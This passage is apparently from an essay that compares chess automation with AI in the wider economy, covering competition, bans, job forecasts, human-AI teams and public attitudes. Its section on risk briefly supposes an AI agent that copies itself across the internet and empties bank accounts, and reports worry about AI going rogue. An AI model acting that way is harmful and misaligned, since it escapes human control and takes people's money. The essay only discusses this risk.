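*Autonomy in chess vs markets* argues that even if most producers disliked replacing people and refused to do it, the cheaper AI-run firms would win. Its example is data labelling, the work of marking up photographs or text so that AI systems can learn from them. The version below uses invented prices.

A hundred firms each sell 100 batches of labelled data a month. AI does the labelling for $100 a batch and people supervise it for another $10. Competition keeps the price at $110. Twenty of the firms then replace their human supervisors with AI at negligible cost, and the quality stays the same. They charge $105 and make $5 a batch. The other 80 firms refuse to follow.

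A buyer will stay with a human-supervised firm only if the supervision is worth more than $5 a batch to them, so the sales depend on how many buyers value it that much.

| Buyers who insist on human supervision | Monthly sales of each of the 80 refusing firms | Monthly sales of each of the 20 AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 250 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 450 |

In the bottom row, four-fifths of the producers refuse to drop human supervision and end up with a tenth of the sales. Their refusal protects jobs only if buyers also refuse products made without that supervision. Chess is different because the audience ultimately pays for professional events, and most of it cares who is playing.

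If most buyers refuse instead, they may still lose, because many of them are companies with competitors of their own. If a product costs $220 to make and half of that is spent on labelled data, a company that buys the cheaper data can make it for $215 and undercut its rivals by about 2 per cent. The people who buy the finished product probably don't know who supervised the labelling.

The blog post goes too far in treating this outcome as more or less inevitable. If labelled data made up only 1 per cent of the product's cost, switching to the cheaper supplier would cut the total by about 0.05 per cent, a saving that a company with principles could afford to ignore. The argument also depends on buyers being able to judge quality for free. When they can't, they may pay extra for a person they can question or sue. Human work is safest from price competition where the final buyer can see who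 did it, or where it makes up a small part of the cost.

### Rules that keep machines out

Chess organisers solved the problem by banning engines from most tournaments. A government could do the same for data labelling by requiring human supervision. Every firm would then have to charge $110 again, and the firms that refused would get their customers back.

Such rules exist. Most countries require doctors and lawyers to have a licence, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012, so cost alone hasn't determined how eggs are produced. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), Khosla says Chinese companies will let AI replace jobs, but German companies are unlikely to, because workers have seats on their boards.

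But a ban is harder to maintain in a market than in a tournament, partly because of foreign competition. A German manufacturer that keeps its staff may lose sales to a Chinese one that doesn't, unless Germany also restricts imports. The world chess championship has no such rival, because a tournament that admits engines produces better chess but can't award the same title.

The second is that fewer people have a reason to report violations. A chess player who secretly uses an engine takes points from an opponent, who will want to complain. If a firm secretly drops its human supervisors and shares the savings with its customers, both sides gain. The supervisors and competing firms lose, but the supervisors may no longer work there, and the competitors have little access to evidence.

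Bans should therefore work best in face-to-face services that one country can regulate, such as surgery, teaching and court hearings. They should work worst for code, text and data, which anyone can send across a border and which don't show who produced them.

### How few livelihoods chess supports

Even if people valued human performance in every field as much as they do in chess, that wouldn't preserve many jobs. Perhaps 300 people in the world make a living mainly from playing chess. At that rate, supporting a million people would take more than 3,000 activities as popular as chess, all competing for the same audiences' time and money.

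Chess supports many jobs besides playing, including coaching, commentary and running websites. Engines have never been able to do most of that work. They can find the best move, but they can't explain it well to a nervous ten-year-old, and general AI may be able to. The chess world has spent thirty years adapting to machines that are superhuman at choosing moves. It has only begun to adapt to machines that can also teach, write and talk, and nobody yet knows how many chess coaches will keep their pupils.

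The small sums in chess also mean that nobody had much to gain by replacing the players. The rough prize-money model used earlier gives about $8 million a year for the top 2,000 players. Khosla's round figures for American doctors are a million people earning $300,000 each, or $300 billion a year. He thinks spending on doctors' services may stay about the same while AI supplies ten times as many services. But a company that could do even part of that work more cheaply would have a far greater incentive to try than anyone has ever had to replace grandmasters.

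### Somewhere else to go

Chess engines surpassed people at only one skill, so a promising junior who decided in 1997 that chess had no future could still become a programmer or a lawyer. Earlier waves of automation also left people other work to move into. Khosla notes that farming fell from a very large share of American jobs in 1900 to 4 per cent by 1970. Farm workers' children and grandchildren found work in factories and offices. Khosla thinks the shift to AI will be much faster, and that retraining will help less because AI may already be able to do the new job too.

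Kasparov hoped that intelligent machines would take over the "more menial aspects of cognition" and leave people free for curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. The philosopher Adam Carter found this attractive when he read Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* in 2017, but he later set out his doubts in Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023). He had assumed that philosophy was safe until he asked ChatGPT to evaluate a theory of practical knowledge and thought the answer deserved something like a B. An AI-generated picture had also recently won an art competition.

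Carter's main criticism is that Kasparov conflated tasks that machines can do with tasks that matter little to people. The two overlapped a good deal when machines washed clothes and did sums while people discussed beauty, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Kasparov's own career is a counterexample, since few people considered world championship chess menial. He has since made a similar point. In the interview excerpts that Friedel published in 2026, he says that chess turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while walking and picking up objects, which any toddler can do, turned out to be extraordinarily difficult.

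Carter also rejects the opposite mistake of thinking that an activity becomes pointless once a machine can do it, and chess supports him on this. He concludes that people will need to be good at delegation, meaning deciding what to hand over to AI and what to keep doing because it belongs in a good life. This is sensible advice for people who can choose, but an employee whose company has decided to automate their job can't.

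Economists also reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. This argument relies on comparative advantage, the idea that everyone should specialise in what they give up least to do. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons, and a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The machine gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. If the person takes over one of the machine's lessons, the two together can produce the same number of lessons and four more reports.

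So the person still has useful work to do as long as machine time is scarce, but that work might pay very little. If an hour of machine time costs $2, the machine can teach a lesson for 10 cents. Unless pupils prefer a human teacher, the person can't charge more than that for an hour's work. Susskind argues more generally that even if some tasks remain for people, nothing ensures enough demand for them to keep everyone in well-paid work.

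### Forecasts for jobs

Khosla estimates in his essay that AI will be able to do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs, or about 64 per cent of all work if the jobs are of equal size. In his March 2026 interview with Fortune, he said that AI would be able to do 80 per cent of jobs by about 2030. He expects each professional to train several "AI interns" for an interim period. After that, he thinks people will no longer need to work, and most of the $15 trillion that Americans earn from labour each year will disappear.

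He expects prices to fall so far that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or perhaps $10,000, will buy more than $100,000 does now. Lower prices help only people who still have an income, so he proposes to abolish income tax below $100,000 a year from 2030 and to tax capital gains at the same rates as wages. He also suggests a national wealth fund or a basic income. "Capitalism is by permission of democracy," he told Fortune, and he doubts that voters would keep giving that permission if capitalism left most of them behind.

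Fortune (2026) summarises more optimistic forecasts from banks and trading firms. Citadel Securities pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and that earlier leaps in productivity had raised real incomes. Morgan Stanley predicted new roles such as chief AI officer. An AI tool at Deutsche Bank's research institute forecast that 92 million jobs would disappear by 2030 and 170 million would be created, a net gain of 78 million.

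The Deutsche Bank figures are less independent than they look. The World Economic Forum published the same two numbers in January 2025, based largely on a survey of employers, so the tool may have repeated an existing forecast. The Forum's numbers also covered changes unrelated to AI, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy. Citadel's figure is a measurement, but one good year for one profession can't show what will happen when AI gets much better at that profession's work. Khosla's forecast is weakened by the fact that a job that can be automated won't necessarily be, which he partly admits by accepting that some societies won't allow it.

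Chess can't settle the forecasters' disagreement about how fast employers will replace people with AI and how many new jobs will appear, because chess had hardly any employers.

### Chess as a warning

Some people draw a pessimistic lesson from chess. Kahn, who misses the arguments that used to follow a game, calls chess "the canary in the coal mine" for the arts. But he accepts Toro's point that doctors and lawyers may benefit from AI's help without losing their jobs.

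Others are more worried about those jobs. They think a person working with an engine was the strongest chess player only for a short period, after which the person had nothing left to add. Khosla's interim period of AI interns looks rather like that short period. If the next stage also follows, the professionals will train their AI interns and then become unnecessary.

Toro's hopeful examples are more vulnerable to this argument than he suggests. His trial lawyer prepares with AI and then has to perform in the courtroom, as a grandmaster prepares with an engine and then plays unaided. But his doctor consults AI while treating the patient, and his engineer uses it at every stage of designing a bridge. The doctor and engineer are more like correspondence chess players, who may use engines throughout the game and whose own contribution has become hard to detect.

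Work also has a cost that chess mostly lacks. A correspondence player who checks the engine's choice does so for pleasure, but an employer has to pay someone to check an AI's work. With g for the value of a good correction, h for the cost of a bad one and p for the chance of being right, the earlier condition for overriding an engine needs an extra term for the cost of the review, w:

p × g > (1 − p) × h + w

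Suppose a reviewer changes something in every batch of work and is right four times in five. Each good change is worth $12 and each bad one costs $8. On average the reviewer adds 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8, or $8 a batch. If the review costs $10, the employer saves money by dropping it, even though the work gets worse. Human–machine teams could therefore have a shorter useful life in business than in chess.

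It could also be longer. In chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, the whole position is visible, and an engine can practise by playing millions of games. In other work, a client often doesn't know exactly what they want, and some important information may exist only in a colleague's memory. An architect can't practise by constructing a million buildings to find out which ones people like. AI may learn to deal with all this, but the speed at which engines overtook chess teams is weak evidence of how long that will take.

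Someone may also have to answer for mistakes. A commenter on Toro's article had asked his doctor about the future of diagnosis, and the doctor replied, "The doctor will specialize in taking responsibility." This job could well last, because patients and courts want a person to hold to account. But it might not employ many people, since approving an AI's diagnosis could take much less time than making one.

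Like the optimists, the pessimists take one feature of chess and assume it holds everywhere. The record suggests that people soon stopped making a visible difference to which move a team played. It doesn't show that people will stop being useful for deciding which goals to pursue, because the rules of chess already set the goal.

### An engine acts only on its board

A chess engine only chooses moves, so if it makes a terrible mistake, someone loses a game. But an AI agent can send messages, run programs and spend money. In their Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman told Cowen he thought most AI systems needed no special oversight, but that an agent capable of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts probably did. Neither had a firm answer for what to do if such an agent were running on computers in an uncooperative country.

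People who know chess well disagree about how dangerous AI is. Demis Hassabis is a strong player who leads Google's AI research, and his company built AlphaZero. He worries about AI going rogue, according to ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026). Kasparov thinks the danger comes from people. "The machine is an amplifier," he says in Friedel's excerpts, and it can amplify good or bad. In his own essay, he complains that predictions of the end of the world are "light on specifics".

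The chess record can't show which of them is right. Stockfish has no ability to go rogue, so the fact that it hasn't is no evidence about systems that could. Nor is it a good test of Kasparov's concern about bad actors, because the most harm they can do with it is to cheat at chess.

The public will probably react differently to general AI than it did to Deep Blue. Newspapers could lose interest in Deep Blue because it didn't affect most readers' lives. People may get used to playing against a machine within a few years, but they are less likely to stop paying attention to something that might take their job. Only half of adults told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, so Kasparov exaggerates when he writes that American attitudes have gone from hopeful to "outright apocalyptic". But AI has become a political issue, which chess computers never were. Bernie Sanders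 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two prominent members of Congress, are campaigning for a nationwide halt to the building of data centres.

### Sorting the predictions

Chess is useful evidence about contests, weaker evidence about things people buy partly because a human made them, and no evidence about the economy as a whole.

| Prediction about general AI | Does chess support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
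| People will keep playing games that machines play better | Yes | They did in chess, and mostly in Go, shogi and poker |
| Human titles will keep their value | Yes, if organisers can keep machines out | Results lost much of their meaning in top correspondence chess, which allows engines |
| People who learn a skill alongside AI will overtake those who learned it earlier | Yes, for skills people still perform unaided | Young players gained most from engines |
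| Audiences will pay more for human art | Leaves it open | Chess fans pay for a contest, and a novel isn't one |
| Professionals will go on improving AI's work for decades | Leaves it open | Chess teams lost their visible advantage quickly, but chess has unusually clear goals |
| People will enjoy their hobbies as much as before | Leaves it open | Counts of players don't measure enjoyment |
| The public will soon stop worrying about AI | Leaves it open | Interest in chess matches faded, but they threatened few people's income |
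| Most people will still earn a living from work | Can't address it | Chess had few jobs to lose, and translation is a closer precedent |
| Cheap goods or new taxes will make up for lost wages | Can't address it | Engines had almost no effect on prices or public finances |
| General AI will stay under human control | Can't address it | An engine can't act outside the game |
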